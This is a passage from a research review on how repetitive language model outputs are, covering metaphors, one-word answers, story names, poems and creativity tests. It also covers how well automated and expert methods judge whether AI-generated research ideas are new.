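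Correcting the description doesn't make the models look much more varied. Most of the rare comparisons come from responses that gave several metaphors when the prompt asked for one. In the newer set, 132 of the 750 responses did this, all from five models, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in these responses. Of the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. In the original set, one model that wrote brainstorming lists supplied more than a third of the recorded comparisons.

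The 617 single-metaphor responses have an effective number of 1.86. Two equally common metaphors would give 2, so someone who saw only this number might think there were two clusters. A report should therefore give the share of the most common answer alongside the effective number.

Models already produce metaphors beyond the two common ones under the ordinary prompt, so a different prompt might bring out the rarer ones more often without any change to the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five other wordings for this purpose, which a later section covers. They didn't test whether every model has the same tail of rarer metaphors.

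The impression of two clusters came partly from a plot that compressed the embeddings into two dimensions, which keep only 18–19% of the variation in the shared responses. Counting clusters in more dimensions is also unreliable, because the result depends on the algorithm and the number of responses. On the 750 newer responses, three clustering methods found 31, 11 and 14 clusters, even though four-fifths of the responses mention a river. On samples of 750 from the original responses, the same methods found 16–18, 2–3 and 1–3 clusters, and on all 2,150 they found 42, 5 and 4.

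Two of the three methods therefore roughly match the original description when the samples are the same size. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the coarser arrangement of those embeddings, and the labels support that explanation, since no other metaphor comes close to the river. But their clustering results are also weak evidence about ideas, because an algorithm can split one idea into several clusters when responses differ in wording or length.

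Time was also a favourable example for the original argument. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their twelve topics before collecting any data, and the responses about time were among the least varied. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the labelled responses about time, compared with 72% for change and 23% for nature. A paper that showed only one of these topics could make the same models look very repetitive or fairly varied.

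### Whether the models are interchangeable

The count of about 8 models among the 50 most similar responses also needs a reference point. Jiang and colleagues compared it with 1, the count if every model answered in its own distinct way. At the other extreme, knowing which model wrote a response would tell a reader nothing about its content. The 50 responses would then resemble a random draw from the pool of 1,250, and the chance that such a draw misses a particular model is:

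C(1200, 50) / C(1250, 50) ≈ 0.125

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The expected count is 25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 22. The observed count of 8 is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. But as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, we can't tell from either extreme what count to expect from 25 varied writers answering the same prompt.

Their metaphor data allow a more direct check. When every model contributes the same number of responses, the average dissimilarity of the whole pool splits exactly into two parts:

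total diversity = average diversity within models + diversity between models

Averaged over the twelve topics, the total is 0.34, of which 0.19 comes from variation within each model and 0.15, or about 44%, from differences between models. The between-model part would be close to zero if the models were interchangeable. Two responses from the same model have an average similarity of 0.805, compared with about 0.65 for two from different models.

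These models clearly differ from one another, at least on metaphors. Some of the difference is probably in form, since five of them tend to offer a list of options and the others don't. The average similarity within models, 0.805, is consistent with the original finding that such averages typically exceed 0.8, so newer models' outputs seem about as repetitive as older models' on this measure.

### What a human baseline has to match

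A model that compares time to a river in 80% of its answers might have collapsed onto one metaphor, or it might be reproducing what people would write, since people have made that comparison since at least Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest checking how often people give the answer that is most common among models. The model would be imitating people accurately if 80% of them also chose the river, but it would be leaving out most of what they write if only 20% did.

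Jiang and colleagues found cases in which two models gave the same response, character for character. But people asked to complete "as busy as a" would also often give the same answer, so even identical responses need to be compared with a human baseline.

People in the baseline should receive the same prompt as the models, with the same limits on length and format. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) distinguishes studies that give recruited people the same task from studies that use writing by people who had no task. Asking people to "write a metaphor involving time" shows how much their answers to the same instruction vary, while metaphors taken from novels show what people write unprompted.

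The human baseline also has to match the model comparison in whether the answers come from one author or several. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* criticises earlier work for comparing one model's agreement with itself across two runs to the agreement between two different people. The human comparison in *NoveltyBench* has a similar weakness. A researcher studying repetition within a model would ideally ask each person several times, whereas a study of similarity between models needs one answer from each of many people.

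The choice of human writers for the baseline also matters. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares stories from *The New Yorker* with two other collections of human stories. On the main axis of style, the magazine's stories were more than two standard deviations from both. A model's output could therefore look conventional or unusual depending on which writers it is compared with.

Researchers also need evidence that people wrote the human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource a small human baseline using three prompts, but they left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They recommend using attention checks and verifying where the text came from. Writing that predates chatbots avoids this problem, but models may have seen it in training.

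The human and model sets should be scored with the same method and should be the same size. In the original metaphor data, one algorithm found about 17 clusters in 750 responses but 42 in all 2,150.

### Human and model stories

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared model stories with human stories written for the same prompts. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in reply to prompts. For each prompt, they selected two human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. The two stories had to be posted within 15 minutes of each other, which made it unlikely that one author had changed a story after reading the other. Each of ten models also wrote two stories per prompt, so every source contributed the same number.

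One study avoided a fixed similarity threshold by asking judges to compare stories. A judge read a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. Two people judged each of 100 such sets and agreed on 86% of them.

When a model wrote the reference and the candidates were a human story and a story from a different model, the judges chose the model's story 91% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, the judges still chose a model's story over another human story 73% of the time, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 11 sets.

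Thennal D K and Hatzel then used an automated method on 53,240 sets. GPT-5 broke each story down into its themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compared these. The method agreed with the human judgments 82% of the time. For most models, it rated a second story by the same model as closer to the reference than the alternative was in 80–90% of comparisons. When a person had written the reference, it rated the other human story as closer only 30.8% of the time.

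Those two figures exaggerate the contrast, because a single model wrote both stories in the model pair while two different people wrote the human pair. The judgments involving different models avoid this problem. Stories from different models resembled each other more than they resembled human stories, and human stories resembled model stories more than they resembled each other. Human stories are probably scattered around a typical story, with model stories close to it. A human story would then usually be nearer to the model stories than to another human story.

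The human figure depends heavily on which models supply the other candidates. With GPT-5 as the judge, and counting only its most confident verdicts, the other human story won 6.8% of comparisons against a group of frontier models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It won 21.6% against mid-sized open models and 50%, the rate expected by chance, against small Olmo models. Thennal D K and Hatzel think the larger models' stories are closer to individual human stories but lack the variety found across human stories. The small models' stories were unlike human ones but similar to each other.

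*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of plots, similarly found that model-written stories for the same prompt often repeat combinations of plot elements, while human stories are more distinct.

The forum is a demanding comparison because its users choose which prompts to answer and write for an audience that votes. The selected stories may therefore be more original than what the same people would write on request. The stories date from 2014 to 2024, and some posted after ChatGPT's release could be model-written, which would make the human set more similar to the models' output and shrink the measured gap.

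The models may also have trained on these stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel doubt that this matters, because they would expect copying to make model stories resemble human ones. Stories from the larger models did resemble individual human stories, so this argument isn't conclusive. But copying from people wouldn't easily explain why the models' stories were even more similar to one another. For short fiction of this kind, the evidence that models are less varied than people is therefore much stronger than a similarity score of 0.8 alone would be.

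## Testing for stereotyped answers, including stereotyped unusual ones

One-word answers are easier to compare than stories, because deciding whether two stories count as the same requires judgment. If a hundred models each name a tree and ninety write "oak", a program can count the matches without embeddings, human raters or a similarity threshold. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) presents a test built on this idea, with published prompts, answers and code. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 prompts, and the October version covers 105 models and 96 prompts.

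### How the census works

Ninety-five of the prompts ask for a member of a category, such as a tree, a virtue or a type of cloud. The other is "Pick a word." Each prompt ends with "Reply with one word only." Parikh sent every prompt to each model eight times, each time in a new conversation, with a requested temperature of 1 and no system prompt (the standing instructions that developers usually place before a conversation). This produced at most 768 answers per model and about 80,000 in total.

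A program lowercases each answer, removes punctuation, keeps the final word and merges plurals with singulars. It discards failed replies, including any longer than 15 words. Two answers match only if their remaining words are identical.

Each answer then receives a score called *answer-choice surprisal*, which is high when other models rarely give that answer:

surprisal = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

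Here n is the number of times the other models gave the answer, N is the total number of answers they gave to the prompt, and V is the number of distinct answers from all the models together. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have an infinite score. A model's overall score is the average score of its answers, in bits.

The other 104 models supply about 830 answers to each prompt. Suppose a prompt has 15 different answers. If 95% of the other models' answers match the model's answer, it scores −log₂(791/847), or about 0.1 bits. If half match, it scores about 1 bit, and if none match, it scores −log₂(1/847), or 9.7 bits. Each additional bit means the answer is half as common among the other models.

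Models that behave very differently can have the same average. A model that gives the 95% answer seven times and a unique answer once averages 1.3 bits, but a model that always gives fairly common answers might average the same. Parikh therefore also reports how often each model gives something other than the modal answer, how often it gives an answer that no other model gave, and how many different answers it gives across its runs.

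The scores depend on which models are in the field, so a model's July and October scores aren't directly comparable. The rankings depend less on the field. When Parikh rescored each July model against a field that excluded other models from its family, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.985 with the old one.

### How much the answers converge

"Serendipity" accounts for 46% of the answers to "Pick a word". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer makes up at least 80% of the total. In the July results, "oak" was 94% of the answers for trees and "hammer" was 94% for tools, while "sapphire", the most common answer for gemstones, was only 26%.

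Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest score in the October field, at 1.00 bits, and gave about 1.2 different answers per prompt in eight runs. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, has the highest, at 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers appeared in no other model's output. For more than half of the models, the share of answers that no other model gave rounds to zero.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain which answers models give most often. In the July data, Parikh found that the modal answer was the word most common in text, among those the models gave, in only 6 of 31 categories. "Serendipity" ranked 48th in text frequency among the 52 words that models picked. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answer would have averaged 20% of responses instead of the observed 61%. "Orange" appeared once in 176 answers about fruit. Parikh suspects that models avoid it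 because it is also a colour, but the data can't confirm that.

Asking for a single word doesn't seem to cause the convergence either. Parikh repeated ten of the July prompts without that requirement, and "oak" appeared in 93% of the free-form replies, compared with 92% of the one-word answers.

### The comparison with people

Psychologists have long collected lists of the category members that people think of first. Parikh used norms published in 2004, which record the first answers of American undergraduates. For categories with both model and human data, the most common answer accounts for an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. "Oak" made up 94% of the models' answers about trees in the July data and 31% of the students' first answers.

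The tasks differed, because the students listed several members of each category, of which the comparison uses only the first, whereas the models had to choose one. The students also came from one country and were mostly of similar age. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would make the real gap larger. On the other hand, the 105 models aren't independent respondents, because many are successive versions from the same developer.

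Small changes in wording can also outweigh the effect. The July models split among sapphire, diamond, ruby and emerald when asked to "Name a gemstone", but when Parikh used the psychologists' phrase, "a precious stone", 87% of the answers were diamond. Parikh therefore reran the models with the psychologists' original wording wherever the prompts had differed from it.

People's answers aren't always more varied than models'. When asked for a country, two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the July models named it once in 174 answers and divided most of their answers among Canada, Japan and France. Still, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories in the July comparison, and the average gap is too wide for these differences in method to explain easily. The result applies to familiar categories in English, so it doesn't establish how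 models compare with people on longer or more demanding tasks.

### Settings that change the result

Anyone who repeats the census has to keep the reply format fixed. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave the July models the same 31 prompts but asked for the answer in JSON. "Serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of the answers to "Pick a word", and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Average surprisal across all prompts fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits.

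The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly strengthened existing preferences. Some models did switch, however. Claude Fable 5, for example, never chose "cerulean" as a colour in ordinary chat but chose it every time in JSON. XML, another data format, had a similar effect to JSON, while asking for the word in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh tried only one wording for each format, so the wording could explain part of the effect. But a developer whose program requests JSON should run the test in JSON, because chat results may overstate the variety the program will get.

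Temperature is harder to control because some providers ignore the requested value. When Parikh reran the July census at a requested temperature of 0, 13 of the 44 models varied as much as before. Some of the models that did respond to the change lost most of their distinctiveness. WizardLM-2's score fell from 2.93 to 1.05 bits, which means its unusual answers had come from sampling widely, not from an unusual first choice.

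Reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, made answers more conventional. The average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning on and 2.10 bits with it off, which means that the answers given with reasoning were roughly one and a half times as common among the other models. Extra thinking evidently doesn't lead a model to look past the obvious answer unless the prompt gives it a reason to.

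### Trends differ by developer

The October scores show no single direction across the industry:

| Model line | Surprisal in bits, from older to newer releases |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.1: 1.32; 4.5: 1.00; 4.8: 1.21; 5: 1.67; 5.5: 1.35 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5: 1.35; 4.6: 1.44; 5: 1.19; 5.5: 1.98 |
| GPT | 4o: 1.63; 5: 1.47; 5.5: 1.28; 5.6 Sol: 1.94; 6 Sol: 1.37; 6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82; 4.3: 1.44; 4.5: 1.17; 4.6: 1.19; 4.7: 1.20 |
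| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61; V3.2: 3.23; V4 Pro: 1.81 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by about 0.2 bits either way, so only the larger changes mean much. Grok became more conventional and then levelled off. In July, Parikh noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the most expensive models in their generations, were less conventional than the cheaper models released alongside them, and suggested that developers might be repositioning their top models. The next releases don't support this. GPT-6 Sol fell back to 1.37 bits and Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 1.76 to 1.30, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet line rose to 1.98.

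DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, so the large gap between them must come from later training. Parikh also ran the census on open models with released checkpoints, which are versions saved at successive stages of training. The largest shift towards conventional answers came with supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo, Parikh found a possible source in the fine-tuning data, where a software tool written by a language model returns the same word that models most often pick. OLMo first gives that word after supervised fine-tuning. This is only a correlation, and Parikh proposes training a model with and without those examples to test whether they cause the answer.

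### Asking for something unusual

Models that avoid the most common answer mostly give the same second one. In the July data, 95% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard, and 35 of the 43 fruits other than apple were mango. Broccoli was 15 of the 18 vegetables other than carrot, although those 18 answers could have come from as few as five models. Claude Fable 5 chose gouda, mustard and mango in all four of its runs. Each was the usual second choice across the models tested, even though the consistency made them look like preferences particular to Claude Fable 5.

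Parikh also checked whether particular pairs of models shared unusual answers more often than expected. After allowing for how often each model avoided the modal answer and how rare its alternatives tended to be, none of the 946 pairs stood out. The test could have missed weak links between models because it used four answers per prompt, but it gave no evidence that the shared second choices came from a few closely related pairs.

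A user who wants something less obvious will usually ask for it. Parikh gave the July models the prompt "Name an unusual fruit" and got these results:

| | "Name a fruit" | "Name an unusual fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | apple, 76% | durian, 44% |
| Second most common | mango, 20% | rambutan, 34% |
| Top three together | 99% | 84% |
| Different answers | 4 | 12 |
| Inverse Simpson number | 1.6 | about 3.1 |

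The request increased variety, tripling the number of different answers and roughly doubling the inverse Simpson number. But if a thousand people each asked one of these models for an unusual fruit, about 780 would get durian or rambutan.

The reason is that a model calculates new probabilities whenever the prompt changes. When the prompt asks for a fruit, "apple" is the most likely answer, or mode. Changing "fruit" to "unusual fruit" makes "apple" unlikely, but it doesn't spread the probability evenly over the less familiar fruits. Durian is a typical unusual fruit, much as an apple is a typical fruit, so "durian" becomes the new mode.

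Durian may be a reasonable answer for one person who asks once, but the repetition is a problem for someone who asks many times, or for many people who each hope to get something different. An answer's strangeness is therefore poor evidence that models rarely give it. To find out how rare an answer is, a researcher can send the "unusual" version of the prompt many times and count the answers, as with the ordinary version.

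This result comes from one prompt, and Parikh had no human answers for comparison. A group of people might well name durian too. Research on fiction tests more broadly what happens when models have to avoid their usual choices.

### Names in stories

Exact matching also works on longer texts if a program can pick out discrete choices such as names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) ran each of five short prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", a thousand times on each of four models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations and "lighthouse". Half of the stories included a lighthouse, and 26.5% included the name Elias.

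The four models wrote a similar kind of story, but averaging their results hides clear differences between them. Gemini strongly favoured the name Elias, GPT-5.4-Mini favoured Mara and OLMo favoured Elara. Claude hardly used any of these names, but it mentioned lighthouses more than the others did and titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

In a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, "Elias" appeared 2.7 times per million words, compared with 2,428 times in the model stories. The comparison is biased against the models, because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in the models' stories, and words chosen that way would probably be rarer elsewhere. The novelists also weren't responding to "Write a story". But neither problem could plausibly account for a 900-fold difference.

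The words weren't especially common in training data either. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3,053, or about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. A model can therefore develop a strong preference that is only weakly present in its training examples. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse stories as a safe choice, but they didn't test this.

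### What happens when the usual names are banned

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested several ways of making names more varied. Its dataset contains 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models. Most prompts gave the model five pictures, or words for them, to include in a fixed order. The main measure was the probability that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories share a name, which is essentially the reciprocal of the inverse Simpson number. Under ordinary prompts it averaged 7.3%, equivalent to about 14 equally common names.

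On average, a model's most common name made up 21% of its named characters. In English, "Elara" made up 18% across the models. The most common name in the American birth records that the researchers used made up 0.7%.

Telling models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. The favourite name's share was 23%, and the probability of a shared name rose in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change wasn't statistically significant. As in the census, reasoning didn't help either. In the four model families that allowed a comparison, names were about as repetitive or slightly more repetitive with reasoning on.

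Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names and forbidding it to use them worked better, but the models then repeated new ones. Gemma 3 27B, which had named 68 characters Tiber in about 200 stories, named 44 characters Hemlock when given the list. Llama 3.3 70B rarely named its characters under the ordinary prompt, but with the list it named 78 of them Zorvath, and its names became more repetitive overall. The names also became less natural. In English stories, the share of characters whose names appear in birth records fell from 52% to 20%.

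Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because reducing repetition in one place increases it in another. In their results, the new repetition was usually much smaller than what the ban removed. The probability of a shared name fell from about 7% to under 2%, excluding Llama 3.3, whose ordinary stories contained too few names for a fair average. Bans therefore reduce repetition, but a program that counts only the forbidden names would report almost complete success and miss Hemlock. Evaluators need to count repeated names again after every attempt to remove them, without relying on a fixed list.

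### Stock words in poems

The prompt "Write a story" leaves nearly everything to the model, so it may produce more repetition than a specific request would. Matthews and Hamilton used much more specific prompts in their poetry study. They obtained their 1.1 million poems with 70,680 requests, each naming a form and a subject. Nineteen models wrote the requests, so that no single wording would shape the results.

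Even when the prompt set the form and subject, different models sometimes began in almost the same way. OLMo 3.1 32B opened a haiku about incarceration with "Cold stone walls confine", and Llama 3.2 3B opened one with "Cold steel walls confine". Haiku were the most repetitive form. Two haiku on the same subject from the same model shared on average 16% of their combined content words, compared with 8% for couplets. Haiku have very few words, and naming the subject in the prompt probably contributes to the overlap.

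Other favourite words were specific to particular models. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. A list of common words pooled across models would therefore omit some of the strongest habits, and a test based on one model's habits may detect few of another's.

The poems' titles show a similar pattern. The requests didn't ask for titles, but the models often added them, and most of these titles appeared more than once. Eleven models wrote a total of 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light".

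## Judging whether a single output is new

Repeated names and stock phrases are easy to spot in a large set of outputs. To judge whether a single output is new, an evaluator has to choose a reference set, search it for the closest matches, decide how similar a match must be for the output not to count as new, and then judge whether the output is any good. An error at any step can make an old idea look new or a poor one look valuable.

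The reference set for a research idea is the published literature, but many developers of AI research systems don't report comparing their systems' ideas with it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems and found descriptions of a novelty check for only 38% of them. That figure is approximate because the people classifying the systems agreed less about novelty checks than about whether the code was public.

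### Matching word sequences

The most mechanical method is to look for runs of words that an output shares with existing text. The Creativity Index (Lu et al., 2024) scores a text by how much of it a program can piece together from passages on the web. For example, six of the eight words in "shall I compare thee to a rainy Tuesday" come from Shakespeare, so the line would score poorly. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) cites this work as evidence that poems by language models contain many verbatim matches with web text.

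Word matching can find copied phrases, but a missing match only shows that the reference text doesn't contain that wording. The sentence "A pulverised masonry block could tint linseed oil" may appear nowhere on the web, but people have coloured paint with ground red earth since prehistory. Rare wording is also poor evidence of a new idea because raising the sampling temperature is enough to produce it.

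### Searching by meaning

A search based on embeddings can find related work that uses different words. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, use one to score the novelty of machine learning ideas from 0 to 5. Their program retrieves related papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and measures the embedding similarity between the idea and each paper. It then combines the results with a language model's own estimate of novelty:

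s = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

similarity-based novelty = 5 × [1 − 1/(1 + exp(−12(s − 0.72)))]

final novelty = 0.7 × similarity-based novelty + 0.3 × model's estimate

The highest similarity gets the most weight because one close predecessor is enough to show that an idea isn't new. The second formula gives a lower novelty score when similarity is higher. For example, the score is 2.5 when s is 0.72.

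Suppose the closest paper has a similarity of 0.95 to the idea, the average is 0.60, and the model estimates the novelty at 4. Then s is 0.81, the similarity-based novelty is 1.3, and the final score is 2.1. The formula can't correct for an incomplete search. If the search misses that paper and the next closest has a similarity of 0.70, the final score rises to about 3.5 even if the average stays the same.

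Wang and colleagues chose the 0.7 and 0.3 weights by comparing scores with human judgments of novelty, though they don't say who the judges were. The correlation was 0.72 for the combined score, 0.70 for similarity alone and 0.65 for the model's estimate alone, so the model's estimate added little. They set the midpoint at 0.72 based on typical similarities in their own collection of papers. Typical similarity probably varies by topic, as with the prompts in the metaphor study. If so, a single midpoint would penalise every idea in a crowded field, even a new one.

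### Expert and model ratings

Experts can recognise an old idea in new words, but they often disagree about how new an idea is. For *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) collected reviews of 6,410 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. About three reviewers had rated each paper's technical and empirical novelty. Schopf and Färber discarded papers whose ratings differed by more than one point, which removed 45% of them. The filter also compared technical ratings with empirical ones, so not all of these differences were disagreements about the same kind of novelty.

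RINoBench is a benchmark of 1,381 ideas. A language model reads a summary of an idea and an average of 25 related papers, then scores the idea's novelty from 1 (everything in it already exists) to 5 (highly novel) and explains the score. Because the benchmark supplies the related papers, it tests how well the model judges the idea's closeness to earlier work separately from how well it searches for that work.

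The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for the five scores, where 100 would be perfect. F1 for a score is high only if the model gives that score to most of the ideas that deserve it and to few others. GPT-5 did best of the seven models, with a macro-F1 of 17.2. No model gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved it.

Choosing scores at random would give a macro-F1 of about 18.5, given how many test ideas have each score. GPT-5's scores were also off by an average of 0.93 points, compared with 0.86 for answering 3 every time. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and they did no better. The best had a macro-F1 of 17.1, and most of the scores were 3 or 4.

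The models' explanations were better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations included about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. These percentages are high partly because the models gave many more arguments than the reviewers did.

Schopf and colleagues argue that models represent novelty more accurately than they score it. They trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from a model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. Across nine open models, the classifier's macro-F1 ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, better than fine-tuning the models on the same scores. The reasoning itself added little, since the average fell only from 22.3 to 20.0 when the classifier used activations from the first token instead.

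The benchmark's scores are also an imperfect standard. The reviewers read whole papers, while the models saw summaries written by another language model. The conference's two rating scales combined novelty with significance, so a new but unimportant idea could get a low score. The results therefore show that these models predict reviewers' ratings badly, which is enough reason not to accept or reject an idea on a model's novelty score alone.

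### Judging whether the output is good

Jiang and colleagues tested how well automated quality scores match human judgments of responses to open-ended requests. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared these judgments with scores from reward models, ratings from language models prompted as judges, and the probabilities that language models assign to each response.

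All three kinds of score matched human ratings less closely when the responses were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop would occur with any judge. If several responses are equally good, the differences between their average ratings are mostly noise, which no judge can predict. Disagreement also makes the averages less reliable. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, for example, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.24.

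Whatever the cause, if a judge gives different scores to equally good answers, a developer who keeps only the top-scoring one will discard the others for no good reason. An unusual answer may be especially likely to be discarded if people disagree about it.

Judges do better when the difference in quality is large. Wang and colleagues gave models 269 pairs of papers on similar topics and asked which one conference reviewers had rated higher overall. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o. In the pairs GPT-5 got wrong, the ratings differed by an average of only 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The reviews are public, so GPT-5 may have seen some of them in training and could be less accurate on new work. These results support using a model to remove clearly weak ideas, but not to choose among the good ones.

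### What creativity tests measure

Psychologists' creativity tests seem to offer a ready-made way to score a single response. In the *Alternate Uses Task*, test-takers list as many creative uses as they can for an everyday object, such as a brick. Raters count the uses and assess how original, varied and detailed they are. The Divergent Association Task scores a list of ten nouns by the distances between the words' embeddings.

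Both tests measure *divergent thinking*, the ability to produce many different responses to an open-ended prompt. Psychologists validated them on people. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) cites evidence that people who do well on the Alternate Uses Task tend to be more creatively active and accomplished in everyday life, including in the arts and sciences. That link may not hold for language models.

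*Probing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a model's training data may already contain the uses it lists in the Alternate Uses Task, and that scores on this task depend on the object chosen. It also notes that the Divergent Association Task relies on how people retrieve words from memory. People find it hard to think of distantly related words, and some are much better at it than others. A model could produce such words in another way, and its score would then be weak evidence of its creativity on other tasks.

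Studies that give these tests to both people and models have produced contradictory results. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes this mainly to differences in method.

Automated originality scores also usually ignore what other respondents wrote, so a hundred identical lists would all get the same score.

### High scores and similar answers

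In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave both tests to 22 language models and 102 people. They also used Forward Flow, a test in which the respondent starts from a given word and repeatedly writes the next word that comes to mind. The score measures how far the words move from the starting point.

Wenger and Kenett used seven models from different developers in their main comparison so that closely related models would not count as separate respondents. They scored the originality of each response automatically, using either its semantic distance from the prompt or the semantic distance between its own words. They then measured how much the respondents differed from one another by embedding each respondent's full list of answers and averaging the distances between lists.

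| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of the three tests, but their answers were much more alike on all three.

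Wenger and Kenett checked whether the format of the answers explained the similarity. When they kept only one-word answers to the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance was 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people. The gap shrank by about half. They also compared their participants with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common. The earlier participants' answers were slightly more varied on the Alternate Uses Task and slightly less varied on the other two, so participants' use of chatbots probably didn't distort the comparison with models much.

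Telling the models to be creative helped a little. The strongest system prompt asked for bold and original answers and promised $200 for the highest score. It raised the distance between models on the Alternate Uses Task from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. A prompt asking for bland, generic answers also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the effect may come from simply changing the prompt.

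Seven models form only 21 pairs per prompt, and each model appears in six of them, so the paper's very small p-values overstate how certain the result is for language models in general. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. But the gap is large on all three tests and matches the later results on single words and stories.

### Research proposals that reuse published methods

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them as new proposals, using a published procedure. Experts had previously rated proposals from that procedure as more novel than human ones. The other 14 were examples that two research teams had released to demonstrate their systems. The experts rated each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came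 from two or three earlier papers without credit.

The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of all the documents.

One confirmed case was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", for estimating how confident a language model is in its answers. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper throughout but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Experts in the earlier study, who had been asked to rate the proposal's novelty and not to look for a source, did not notice the match.

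Asking Gupta and Pruthi's experts to look for copying could also have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered the score by at least two points, and the final figures include these corrections. A larger problem is that the experts didn't examine any human-written proposals in the same way, so the study shows that a substantial share of the model-written documents reused existing methods, but not that people do so less often.

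It also can't show how the overlap arose. The procedure put related papers in the model's prompt, so the source may have been among them. The model may also have learned the method in training, or arrived at it by combining familiar techniques. Which explanation is right matters for deciding whether the model copied, but the proposal isn't new to the field in any of these cases.

Automated checks missed most of this. The procedure included a search of Semantic Scholar for similar papers, which rejected only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested whether models could detect them:

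| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they had the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, detected none of the 36 copies they were tested on. All the test documents were copies, so the results don't show how often these methods would wrongly flag original work. Newer models may search better. For now, it is sensible to have an expert look specifically for the closest earlier work before rating an idea's novelty.

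### A finding that matched unpublished work

A literature search can't find unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described a DNA pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched a large DNA database, according to Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*. The function of the newly described system was still unknown.

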